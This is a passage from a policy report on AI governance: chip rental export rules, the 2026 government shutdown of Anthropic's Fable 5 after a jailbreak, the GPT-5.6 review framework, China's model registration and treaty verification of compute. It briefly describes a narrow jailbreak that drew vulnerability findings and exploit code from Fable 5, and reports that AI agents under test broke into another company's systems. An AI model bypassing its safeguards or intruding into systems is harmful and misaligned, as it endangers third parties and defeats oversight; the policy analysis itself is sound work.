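| A run at California's threshold | 10²⁶ | over 10 years |
| The largest run with a published estimate | 5 × 10²⁶ | 53 years |

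The limit therefore stops a Chinese company from training a frontier model at one foreign site without a licence, though the company could still train a model that would have been close to the frontier two years ago. The limit is sensible if the aim is to slow the leading Chinese developers, but it would do little to keep older abilities from spreading.

Because the licence covers the chips, the United States has leverage over providers in other countries. A data centre operator in Malaysia may not need American approval for its building or electricity, but it wants Nvidia's next chips. Stan, citing a Financial Times report, notes that Malaysia has told 117 approved data centre projects to comply. Nvidia had already begun to restrict access itself. Ten days before the rule took effect, *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) described a 51 per cent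 non-Chinese quota for the company's cloud partners.

One country can thus regulate rentals far beyond its borders as long as it controls the supply of chips. But the rule depends on a customer's nationality rather than on what the customer builds. It does not require anyone to test a model, and a developer from a country without an embargo can rent thousands of chips without explaining what they are for. Enforcing a general licence for AI developers would require checks on every large customer, including American ones, which is roughly what Egan and Heim proposed.

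The terms may still change, as BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster advises companies to consider commenting on the threshold and on how the rule combines linked data centres. The firm also disputes some of BIS's statements about whether earlier rentals to Chinese companies were legal.

### How much Chinese developers depend on rented chips

Moonshot has looked for Nvidia chips in several places. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, said that Moonshot had acquired servers with advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand, possibly to train its models. In November *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* (Hess, 2026) described a search in Europe. In Europe, Moonshot mainly wanted chips for inference but also asked about clusters for training, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot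 reportedly looked at European data centers*. Bloomberg obtained documents that showed a contract for 32 B300 servers inside China. Moonshot disputes the documents, according to *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026).

The new rule had an effect within days. The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips* reported that Moonshot had dropped a plan to use Nvidia's chips at an Indonesian data centre. At $7.19 an hour each, $150 million would rent about 2,400 B300s for a year. If B300s are as fast as B200s, that is seven times the rule's limit and enough for about 7 × 10²⁵ operations over the year.

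Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months. It expects the interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing power, according to unnamed people cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). A company hurt by a rule has some reason to exaggerate the damage. The forecast also assumes a complete loss of access, while the rule allows licences and rentals below the limit.

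Prices support the claim that Chinese customers rented a lot. Liquid Compute's chief executive told Bloomberg that Asian data centres with Chinese customers had spare capacity and were trying to sell it in the United States. The rental price of a B300 rose for most of the year, then fell 7 per cent between the end of October and 24 November, though one month's fall could have other causes. Buying is a poor substitute for renting because a B300 server costs up to $3.4 million on Shenzhen's grey market, enough to rent eight B300s, the usual number in a server, for nearly seven years at November's price.

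A slower release schedule would delay the public's access to dangerous abilities, though not by years. Moonshot's latest model was 64 days behind the frontier when its weights were released, and the gap grows until the next release. If every new model started 64 days behind, the average lag would be about five months with a release every six months, and about eight months with one a year. Other developers could shorten this lag by publishing their own weights between Moonshot's releases.

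Z.ai, a Chinese developer, had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November. The Business Times reported that the delay was partly due to American companies' defences against distillation, and that the new rule could push the launch into 2027. Chinese developers therefore rely on the outputs of American models as well as on rented chips, and an American company can restrict the use of those outputs by protecting its own models.

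In the meantime, Z.ai released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets the model match others about three or four times its size. If that is right, the next restriction on rented chips will hinder Z.ai less than this one.

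## What happened when governments required permission

American chip rules limit who can get the hardware to train a model. In June 2026 the Commerce Department applied its export powers to two finished models, and their developer switched them off worldwide the same night. China has made companies register public AI services since 2023. Neither government calls its system licensing, but both have made companies wait for official approval. Their experience is therefore the best evidence so far on whether licensing can work.

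### A review that companies could decline

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company withheld it from wide release. The White House responded by drafting an executive order. The first version would have asked developers to share models up to 90 days before release, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026). President Trump pulled that version on 21 May, reportedly because he feared it would hold American companies back against Chinese ones.

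Trump signed a milder version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), puts the director of the National Security Agency in charge of deciding which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking ability. Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to "trusted partners", whom officials help to choose. The public could wait longer than 30 days, because the partners get access first. Under Section 3(c), none of this can be read as authorising a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

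The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that the scheme would have gaps if major developers declined to take part, or if 30 days was too short to find the risks. Arnold & Porter noted that the order did not specify what would happen to a company that stayed out. But the first company to get into trouble had taken part in government testing.

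### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer and was available only to a small group of organisations, for defending software against attack. Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, or way around Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could use one.

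At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence to export either model or to give any foreign national access to it, anywhere in the world, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company did not comply, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off access for everyone, including Americans.

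Lutnick relaxed the restrictions in two steps. On 26 June he let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and let its foreign employees use the model again. He kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. Fable 5 stayed restricted until 30 June, when he withdrew the controls on both models. It became available again the next day.

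In exchange, Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, adds that Lutnick could reimpose the restrictions if the company broke its promises. Anthropic was therefore subject to something very like licence conditions, even though Commerce no longer required a licence.

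Stopping the models took a few hours. An American company controlled the servers that held the weights, and it obeyed, so the government did not need inspectors, a compute threshold or a count of anyone's chips. Lutnick had aimed at foreign users, but the shutdown also cut off American security teams. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions.

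### Two accounts of the danger

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models. Officials also blamed Anthropic's behaviour, saying that Amazon had raised the jailbreak and Anthropic had failed to respond seriously. A senior official accused the company of "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

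Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), defended the decision before a House committee in July. Members asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House. Kessler would not confirm the report, but said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on an evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). He said such evaluations were done by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body. The State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary export licence applications, had not formally reviewed the letter, and Kessler said they did not have to.

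According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government's letter contained no details of the danger, and officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, one that unlocks a particular behaviour. A universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities, is much more serious, and nobody had found one for Fable 5. Anthropic argued that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would stop all new releases if the same standard applied to everyone, since no developer can prevent every jailbreak. It still thought the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in a statute.

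Anthropic later ran the same tasks on other models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could find the vulnerabilities described in Amazon's report. Every model Anthropic tried could write the attack demonstration, including the small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but the government has published nothing to contradict it. On 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, had asked Lutnick whether rival or open-weight models had the same ability and whether his department had tested them all by the same standard (letter in Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026)).

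The government had a better argument than the jailbreak itself. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, which Anthropic describes as better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other, so a worse jailbreak could have given users much more of that ability. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 12 June, an official wanted the model locked down until the government had hardened its national security systems, perhaps within weeks. This is the familiar argument for using a delay to repair defences, and it does not depend on how serious Amazon's discovery was. But the same argument would have justified holding Fable 5 back before its release, and a person close to Anthropic told Reuters that officials had tested the model beforehand and approved it.

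If that is right, officials reversed their judgment within three days. Either the tests had missed something important or officials overreacted, and either would cast doubt on the government's ability to judge safety. The dispute ended after Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says the classifier blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also refuses harmless programming requests more often. It also says that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. If the old ones were that strong, it is hard to see why the model had to come off the market.

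Part of the trouble was that there was no agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have since begun drafting one. Anthropic's proposal would score a jailbreak on how much more it lets an attacker do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes and how easily others could discover it. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion, because it adds little to what existing tools allow. A scale like this would help a regulator explain its decisions, though it is uncomfortable that the regulated companies are writing it.

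Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes speculation that officials had singled Anthropic out. There is no proof of this, but outsiders cannot rule it out without published criteria.

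### Whether answering a prompt is an export

The legal basis was also doubtful. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for something it could previously do without one. Just Security describes these letters as a fairly routine way to block chip sales to particular Chinese customers, but Commerce had never used one to keep a product from all foreigners.

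Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries. Those countries include China and Russia, but Lutnick's order also covered Canadians.

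Both grounds assume that Anthropic was exporting something. When Fable 5 answers a customer in Toronto, the model's weights stay where they were. American law treats some disclosures to foreigners inside the country as exports, but only if the company "releases" technology or source code to them. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, argues that answering a prompt probably does not qualify, because the user never sees the model's weights, design or code. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology.

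The government's most promising answer is distillation, in which a laboratory copies a model's abilities from its outputs. If a foreign laboratory can do this, as Anthropic has complained, then access to the model does give away the technology. The essay replies that this laborious copying looks much like reverse-engineering ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which a computer translates into object code that people can hardly read. Skilled engineers can sometimes work back from object code to source code, yet the rules do not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

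The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested another legal basis, under which each answer from a model might itself be controlled technology if it contained information necessary to develop a controlled item. This could apply to some answers, such as detailed help with a weapon, but in his letter Lutnick restricted the models as a whole and did not say which items they could help to develop.

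Mayer Brown adds that BIS's earlier opinions on cloud computing count against the letter, as does the Remote Access Security Act, which would make little sense if BIS already had power over remote access. A legal technology company with staff in Canada sued on 23 June, but Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, so the courts may never decide whether BIS had that power. The November rule on overseas data centres avoided the problem by requiring licences for the chips.

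Export law applies more clearly to model weights, since sending someone the weights probably releases the technology. But the regulations exempt software that is already widely available, and that exemption presumably covers weights anyone can download. Export law therefore gives the government the most power over weights that companies already keep private.

### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

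On 25 June, before Anthropic's case was resolved, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed and opened a preview to about 20 companies the next day, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). But it objected that such a process should not "become the long-term default" (Engadget's *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6*).

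CAISI tested the model further, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. The administration cleared a wide release on 8 July, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and OpenAI launched the model the next day, 13 days after the preview began. Altman said the company had made "many changes" after talking to officials, and called the government's technical abilities "impressive" (Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026)). His account is the best evidence that the reviewers added something, but he will need their goodwill for his next model, and he did not say what the changes were.

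Officials finished the framework for future reviews by their deadline of 1 August and went through it with industry at the White House three days later. They did not publish it, but Axios' *Scoop* (4 August 2026) reported some of its contents, citing people briefed on the meetings. The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". Reviewers keep the model in a secure environment for up to 30 days and log everyone who uses it.

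The developer's own employees would also have limited access during the review. If officials enforce that limit, the review would restrict a company's use of its own unreleased models, which a licence for public release does not. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, points out that such internal use mattered by August, because AI agents that OpenAI was testing, some of them running on an unreleased model, had recently broken into another company's systems.

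In September more than 25 organisations from the political left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. It was still secret on 13 October, when Conner listed the open questions about it, including whether companies may share their models with foreign governments.

### Who gains from secret rules

The coalition argued that secrecy favours the biggest companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), although an official said the administration was talking to "many more" companies. Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) reports that smaller and open-source developers were mostly absent from the August preview. A company that has read the rules can plan its tests and launch dates around them, while one that hasn't must decide whether to volunteer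 for a review without knowing what it involves or whether its model would qualify.

The framework could help or hurt open-weight developers. It excludes their models and disclaims any restriction on open models after release, so a company trying to catch up with the leaders can skip a month's wait. But Nolan reports the argument that exclusion could hurt these companies by pushing customers towards government-approved closed models. Companies that work with open weights are unsure whether they could submit their models for review. Most small companies are probably too far behind the frontier for the framework to apply to them.

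This fear is reasonable, but nobody has yet shown that a small developer lost business because of the framework. Being on the list of trusted partners is a more concrete advantage. About 20 companies, all approved by the government, had GPT-5.6 nearly two weeks before their competitors.

### Whether this was licensing

Critics on the left and right say that the administration had created a licensing system without admitting it. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank on the right, describes the June order as an involuntary licensing system in practice. It adds that nobody, apparently including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Conner, argues from the left that the steps together amounted to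 licensing, though no single one did. OpenAI could hardly treat a request as optional after what happened to Anthropic.

Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but he objects to leaving that power with one president. A president could secretly give one political party early access to a new model before an election, or hold back a company competing with one his family had invested in. Conner wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, with compulsory disclosure and court review.

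In its defence, the administration can point to Section 3(c) and to the word "voluntary". Kessler weakened that defence in July. When a congressman asked what would happen if the next developer did not come forward, he replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

In the summer of 2026 the government used the powers of a licensing authority over Anthropic and OpenAI, at least for a time. It lacked most of what makes a licensing system usable, such as published criteria, a binding deadline and a clear route of appeal. This is good evidence that officials can withhold permission, but it provides little evidence of how a properly designed system would perform.

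### China's register

China has published rules, which the American system lacks. Its Interim Measures for generative AI took effect in August 2023. A company must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) if it offers the public a service that could influence opinion or mobilise people, a category that in practice covers nearly every chatbot. The Chinese term for this registration, *bei'an*, means filing a record rather than obtaining a licence, but companies generally wait for the CAC's approval before launching.

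The Measures exempt research, internal business use and services not offered to the public in mainland China. An app that only connects to a registered model can follow a simpler local procedure.

A technical standard from February 2024 specifies what to test. The company, or a firm it hires, checks samples of the training data and puts questions to the model from a bank of at least 2,000. The questions cover 31 risks, including subversion, discrimination and breaches of privacy. At least 90 per cent of a sample of 1,000 answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it ought to refuse. It may refuse no more than 5 per cent of those it ought to answer, so a company cannot pass with a model that refuses everything. Officials then run their own tests.

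These pass marks are better suited to censorship than to preventing catastrophe. A model can give 100 bad answers in 1,000 and still pass, which may be tolerable for political remarks but not for instructions on making a pathogen. The standard tells companies to watch for models that could deceive people, copy themselves or help to make biological weapons, but it includes no test for any of these.

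The register shows that a state can process many applications. The CAC had registered 302 services by the end of 2024, and more than 700 a year later. Most American proposals would cover only a handful of frontier developers, but a serious examination of a frontier model would be much deeper than the CAC's reviews.

Delay is harder to measure, because the CAC publishes the services it has registered but not the applications it has turned down or how long its decisions took. Baidu showed its Ernie Bot in March 2023 and opened it to the public at the end of August, but regulators were still writing the rules for most of that time. An employee of one company told the Financial Times in 2024 that the company had failed at first without a clear explanation, and that the whole process took months. Still, registration has not crippled Chinese developers, who have stayed within months of the frontier.

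Compliance is patchy among smaller services. In a campaign that began in April 2025, the CAC dealt with more than 3,500 AI apps, mini-programs and other products within about two months. Operating without registration was only one of the offences it targeted, so some of these products may have been registered. Still, the figure suggests that the market was much larger than the register of a few hundred names, and that officials had to police it after the fact.

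### Models that neither government could hold back

| | United States, 2026 | China, since 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| What brings a model in | Advanced hacking ability | A service offered to the public |
| Criteria | Classified or unpublished | Published |
| Wait | Up to 30 days before partners get access | No published figure; months in some cases |
| Open weights | Left out of the framework | Covered when a company offers them as a public service |
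| Official description | Voluntary | Filing |

Each government controls what companies offer within its reach, but not what happens outside it. China can block an unregistered foreign chatbot at its border, but it cannot make OpenAI submit a model for testing. The CAC's approval of DeepSeek's chatbot applies to what Chinese users see, while anyone abroad can download DeepSeek's weights and retrain the model to ignore Chinese censorship.

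The United States has the same problem in reverse. While Fable 5 was offline, anyone could still use Kimi K2.7, which, according to Anthropic's tests, could do everything described in the report that had led to the shutdown. Lutnick could not have recalled Kimi K2.7 with a letter, because Moonshot is a Chinese company and copies of the model's weights were already on other people's computers.

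## International supervision of chips and training

The shutdown of Fable 5 did not restrict Chinese models. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that any national limit has this weakness and will fail unless rivals accept the same limit. They estimate that if the United States alone stopped developing more capable AI, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if China stopped too, a developer elsewhere would catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

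Some limits depend more than others on what other countries do. Requiring an American company to protect its model weights from theft is useful whatever China does, but stopping the company from training a model achieves much less if a Chinese company trains a similar one six months later.

### A club of regulators or a ban

Belfield would leave licensing to national regulators and create an International AI Agency to check their work. The agency would write common standards for risk assessment, testing and security. Like the IAEA, it would also help countries benefit from the technology. Belfield contrasts this agency with a proposed body that would certify countries and leave them to supervise their own companies, much as international aviation rules work. His agency would also monitor companies directly and might eventually inspect their data centres.

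A second treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, would give the agency its power. Members would not export large quantities of the newest AI chips to any country whose regulation the agency had not found adequate, and would resume exports once the country complied. Only a few governments would need to join, because the essential suppliers are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. The agreement would also stop countries from using lax rules to attract AI developers, as tax havens attract money.

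Belfield expects the agency to start without China because of US-Chinese rivalry, Chinese objections to existing export controls and American fears of espionage. Leaving China out would make the agency easier to set up but much less useful. The threat to withhold chips might persuade the United Arab Emirates or Saudi Arabia, which import them in large numbers, but China already faces export controls and is building its own.

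Scher and colleagues at MIRI propose a treaty led jointly by the United States and China. They fear that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods could cause human extinction, so they want to halt its development, possibly for decades. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, had already drafted a ban on training above an agreed amount of compute, and MIRI's draft specifies the amounts.

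| Activity | Rule in MIRI's draft |
|---|---|
| Training with up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve |
| Training with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Groups of chips more powerful than 16 H100s | Allowed only at declared, monitored sites |

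MIRI's *Summary* (2026) keeps these limits. The ban would start at a hundredth of California's threshold and less than a third of the compute DeepSeek used for V3. MIRI puts the cost of a training run that size at about a million dollars, so the treaty would cover cheap models as well as expensive ones.

Each country would have 120 days to find its larger groups of chips and bring them into declared sites. It would update its register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Owners could keep their chips and go on running existing models.

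Governments would also have to restrict research into better training methods. Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year. At that rate, in five years a run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve what takes 2.4 × 10²⁶ today, so a cap on compute alone would soon become ineffective. They admit that banning research is normally a bad idea, but think it is feasible here because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and inspectors could interview them. This part of the treaty would probably be the hardest to enforce, since a researcher can test some ideas on a few chips.

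Nobody knows whether 10²⁴ is the right limit. MIRI calls the limit a gamble that no one could build superintelligence with less compute, using the methods available when the treaty starts. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests that officials keep such a limit current by adjusting it whenever a model matches an earlier one's test results with less compute.

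### How the IAEA checks a nuclear programme

Both designs borrow from the IAEA. A government that accepts full safeguards first declares all the nuclear material on its territory and where it is kept. It also gives the agency the designs of its nuclear facilities. Inspectors then check whether the declaration is accurate and complete.

To check accuracy, they use a simple sum for each part of a plant:

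material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 400 kilograms of enriched uranium, receives 200 and ships 180. It should have 420 kilograms left. If inspectors find only 418, the other two kilograms may be stuck in the pipes, the weighing may be wrong, or somebody may have taken the material.

The agency judges such gaps against a "significant quantity", roughly the amount that might be enough to make a bomb. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or enough highly enriched uranium to contain 25 kilograms of uranium-235. A country might need only weeks to turn highly enriched uranium into bomb parts. The agency therefore aims to detect the diversion of one significant quantity of it within a month, according to a report on Iran by the IAEA (2025). Between visits, it relies on cameras and on seals that show whether anyone has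 opened a container.

The agency does all this fairly cheaply. The IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) sets aside €171.4 million for nuclear verification in 2026, or 39 per cent of the operating budget. That is about $200 million, roughly what it costs to own a one-gigawatt data centre for nine days. The agency has about 2,500 employees, of whom 350 are inspectors, according to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! 350 inspectors for global nuclear safety*. In 2024 it carried out checks at more than 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations, so the 2026 verification budget comes to about €130,000 for each.

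Funding for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is not keeping up with its work. Member states froze its total 2026 budget at the 2025 level, with no allowance for inflation. The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) describes a growing workload and an increasing reliance on voluntary contributions to improve equipment and methods.

The International Atomic Energy Agency's early safeguards concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly missed secret ones (Baker, 2023, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*). Iraq came close to building a bomb despite inspections. Governments responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, under which countries declare more of their nuclear activities and inspectors can visit suspicious places more easily. Baker found no known major failures in countries that had accepted the protocol. Much of the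 information about secret sites still comes from national intelligence agencies, which choose what to share.

A government can also shut inspectors out. After Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran denied the IAEA access to its enriched uranium. In March 2026 the IAEA (2026) said it had been unable to check the material for more than eight months and could not give assurances that none had been diverted. The agency had stopped all inspections in Iran in February and had barely resumed them by June, its director general told the board (IAEA (2026)). The inspectors knew at once that they had lost access but could not restore it themselves.

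### The same steps for chips

Most parts of this system have a counterpart for AI chips, though some of the counterparts do not work yet.

| Nuclear safeguards | Counterpart for chips | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration of material and sites | Register of chips and data centres | Possible once the law requires it |
| Material accounting | Serial numbers and a record of every sale and move | Possible for new chips, incomplete for old ones |
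| Significant quantity | A number of chips | Easy to set, hard to keep right |
| Seals and cameras | Seals and cameras | Possible now |
| Measuring enrichment | Finding out what the chips have computed | Rough methods now, reliable ones years away |
| Search for secret sites | Satellites, electricity records and informants | Works for large sites |

Accounting should be easier for chips than for uranium, because inspectors can count chips exactly. If a data centre starts with 20,000 chips, receives 4,000 and ships 1,000, then 23,000 should remain. If inspectors find 22,950, then 50 are missing, and they can identify those from the serial numbers. Old chips are harder to account for, because nobody registered them when they were sold. Scher and colleagues propose tracing them through several years of sales records from manufacturers and dealers.

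A significant quantity is harder to define for chips than for uranium, because the number of chips needed for a dangerous model depends on training methods, which keep improving, while the amount of uranium in a bomb depends mostly on physics. MIRI chose a limit of 16 H100s because even an efficient developer would need two years to perform 10²⁴ operations on them. If methods improved threefold in a year despite the research ban, the equivalent limit would be about five chips.

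Deadlines would also have to be tighter. At the usual 40 per cent efficiency, a site with 100,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in 29 days, and the largest sites of 2026 would need only a few. Inspectors who came once a month might therefore arrive after the run had finished. They would have to stay at the site, as MIRI proposes, or monitor it continuously from elsewhere.

Monitoring what chips do is the least developed step. Ansari rates 20 hardware measures by readiness. Cloud companies' billing records and rough monitoring of electricity use are available now. But electricity use alone is not enough to distinguish AI training from a climate simulation, and nobody has published how often such monitoring raises false alarms. Even in domestic law, the European Union, Britain and the United States under Biden's order relied on developers' own figures for training compute, with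 no independent technical check.

The most direct solution would be a meter on the chip that counted its operations. Nvidia's H100 already has counters, but they were designed for finding faults, and the chip's control software can access them, so a government that wanted to cheat could probably alter them. Engineers have proposed building many small security circuits into each chip, which would take up less than 1 per cent of it, or enclosing the chip with a second processor that monitors everything it does. Ansari cites an estimate that chipmakers would need between 18 months and four years to develop such features, and that it would take four more years for enough chips to have them. If a treaty were signed today, the best tools for enforcing it might therefore not be in place for between five and a half and eight years.

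That timetable may be pessimistic, because a treaty would give governments a reason to hurry. Scher and colleagues think that engineers could add monitoring equipment to existing chips in one to two years if officials already knew where the chips were. Ansari also argues that the hardware need not be tamper-proof, as long as inspectors can detect attempts to tamper with it. IAEA seals work on the same principle.

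Until then, people would have to do the checking. Companies would worry about their secrets, but Baker points out that governments have accepted greater risks to theirs. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear missiles were and let the other side's inspectors visit. Baker roughly estimates that inspecting data centres would directly cost no more than about what countries already pay for nuclear safeguards.

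Baker concludes that verification could become as manageable for AI as it was for nuclear weapons if governments prepare methods of checking chips that protect the owners' data and start with a limited system that they could expand quickly. Ansari's ratings, published three years later, suggest that such checking methods are still far from ready.

A proposal published by AI Frontiers would avoid the wait for new hardware by giving auditors access to AI companies. Auditors could compare a company's training records with its electricity and cloud bills and question its staff. Such audits could begin soon and seem well suited to a government that supervises its own companies or works with allies. They are less suited to rivals, because a Chinese auditor inside OpenAI might learn the training methods that the company most wants to protect. Auditors would also see only the companies and sites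 they had been told about.

### Whether a government could hide a training run

A treaty also has to deal with sites that nobody declares. With Nvidia's current B300 chip, and the speed and efficiency assumed earlier, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes:

10²⁶ ÷ (2.3 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 86,400) ≈ 1.26 million chip-days

A developer that wanted to finish in 100 days would need about 12,600 chips. Each draws up to about 1.4 kilowatts, so together they would draw up to about 18 megawatts, not counting the rest of the servers or the cooling. On older H100s, the same job would take 28,900 chips and 20 megawatts. Newer chips therefore reduce the number of chips needed much more than they reduce the power, which helps anyone searching for the site by its electricity use.

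A run of 10²⁴ operations needs a hundredth of the chips, power and money. A developer could finish it in 100 days with 126 B300 chips, which fit in 16 ordinary servers. The chips would draw about 180 kilowatts, roughly as much as a supermarket. Renting them at November's price would cost $2.2 million, compared with $217 million for the larger run.

A patient developer could use a smaller site for longer. The upper figure in each range below assumes the usual 40 per cent efficiency. The lower figure follows Scher and colleagues, who assume 50 per cent efficiency and less precise arithmetic that runs twice as fast.

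| H100s at the site | Time for 10²⁶ FLOP | Time for 10²⁴ FLOP | Whether others could find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 12 to 29 days | Less than a day | Very likely |
| 10,000 | 4 to 10 months | 1 to 3 days | Probably |
| 1,000 | 3 to 8 years | 12 to 29 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 32 to 79 years | 4 to 10 months | Difficult |
| 16 | 200 to 500 years | 2 to 5 years | Very difficult |

The last column summarises informed guesses by Scher and colleagues, not test results. Satellites can detect large sites by their buildings, heat and power lines, and inspectors could visit any factory that used a suspicious amount of power. Intelligence agencies could probably still find a site with about 10,000 H100s. With about 1,000, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take so long that the model would probably be out of date before it was finished.

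A secret run at California's threshold is therefore risky for a government that wants to preserve a treaty, but it is possible. The government might complete one within a year at a site just too small for intelligence agencies to find. By March 2026, the IAEA had gone almost that long without seeing Iran's uranium.

A run of 10²⁴ operations is much easier to conceal. Satellites and electricity records would not reveal 16 servers, so officials would depend on sales records, informants and undercover investigations. Nuclear tests are easier to detect because they shake the ground, and an international network of about 300 stations monitors for them. A small training run produces no signal detectable from abroad. MIRI accepts that its limit of 16 chips probably cannot be monitored reliably.

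Governments therefore face a choice between a limit they can enforce and one that covers cheaper models. With a limit of 10²⁶ operations, inspectors have a reasonable chance of finding violations, but many models as capable as DeepSeek's V3 would be legal. A limit of 10²⁴ would ban such models, but a government or a well-organised company could probably train one in secret. Spreading the training across several sites would make each site harder to find.

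### Smuggled chips

A secret site needs chips that appear on no register, and smugglers have already moved many such chips. Scher and colleagues write that between 100,000 and 1 million H100s have probably been smuggled into China, but they do not explain how they arrived at this range. Using indirect evidence, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024 alone, with a median estimate of 140,000.

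Both ranges are wide because nobody can count the chips directly. Even so, the low end of MIRI's range is ten times the number of chips a hard-to-find site would hold. The chips are presumably scattered among many buyers, and a government would have to gather them quietly before it could use them for one large training run.

Court cases offer firmer evidence of smuggling, but for far fewer chips. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty to smuggling in a case involving at least $160 million of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. At $40,000 each, that is about 4,000 chips, enough for a training run of 10²⁴ operations in about a week but too few to train a frontier model in a reasonable time. Prosecutions show that investigators catch some smuggling, but not what share goes undetected.

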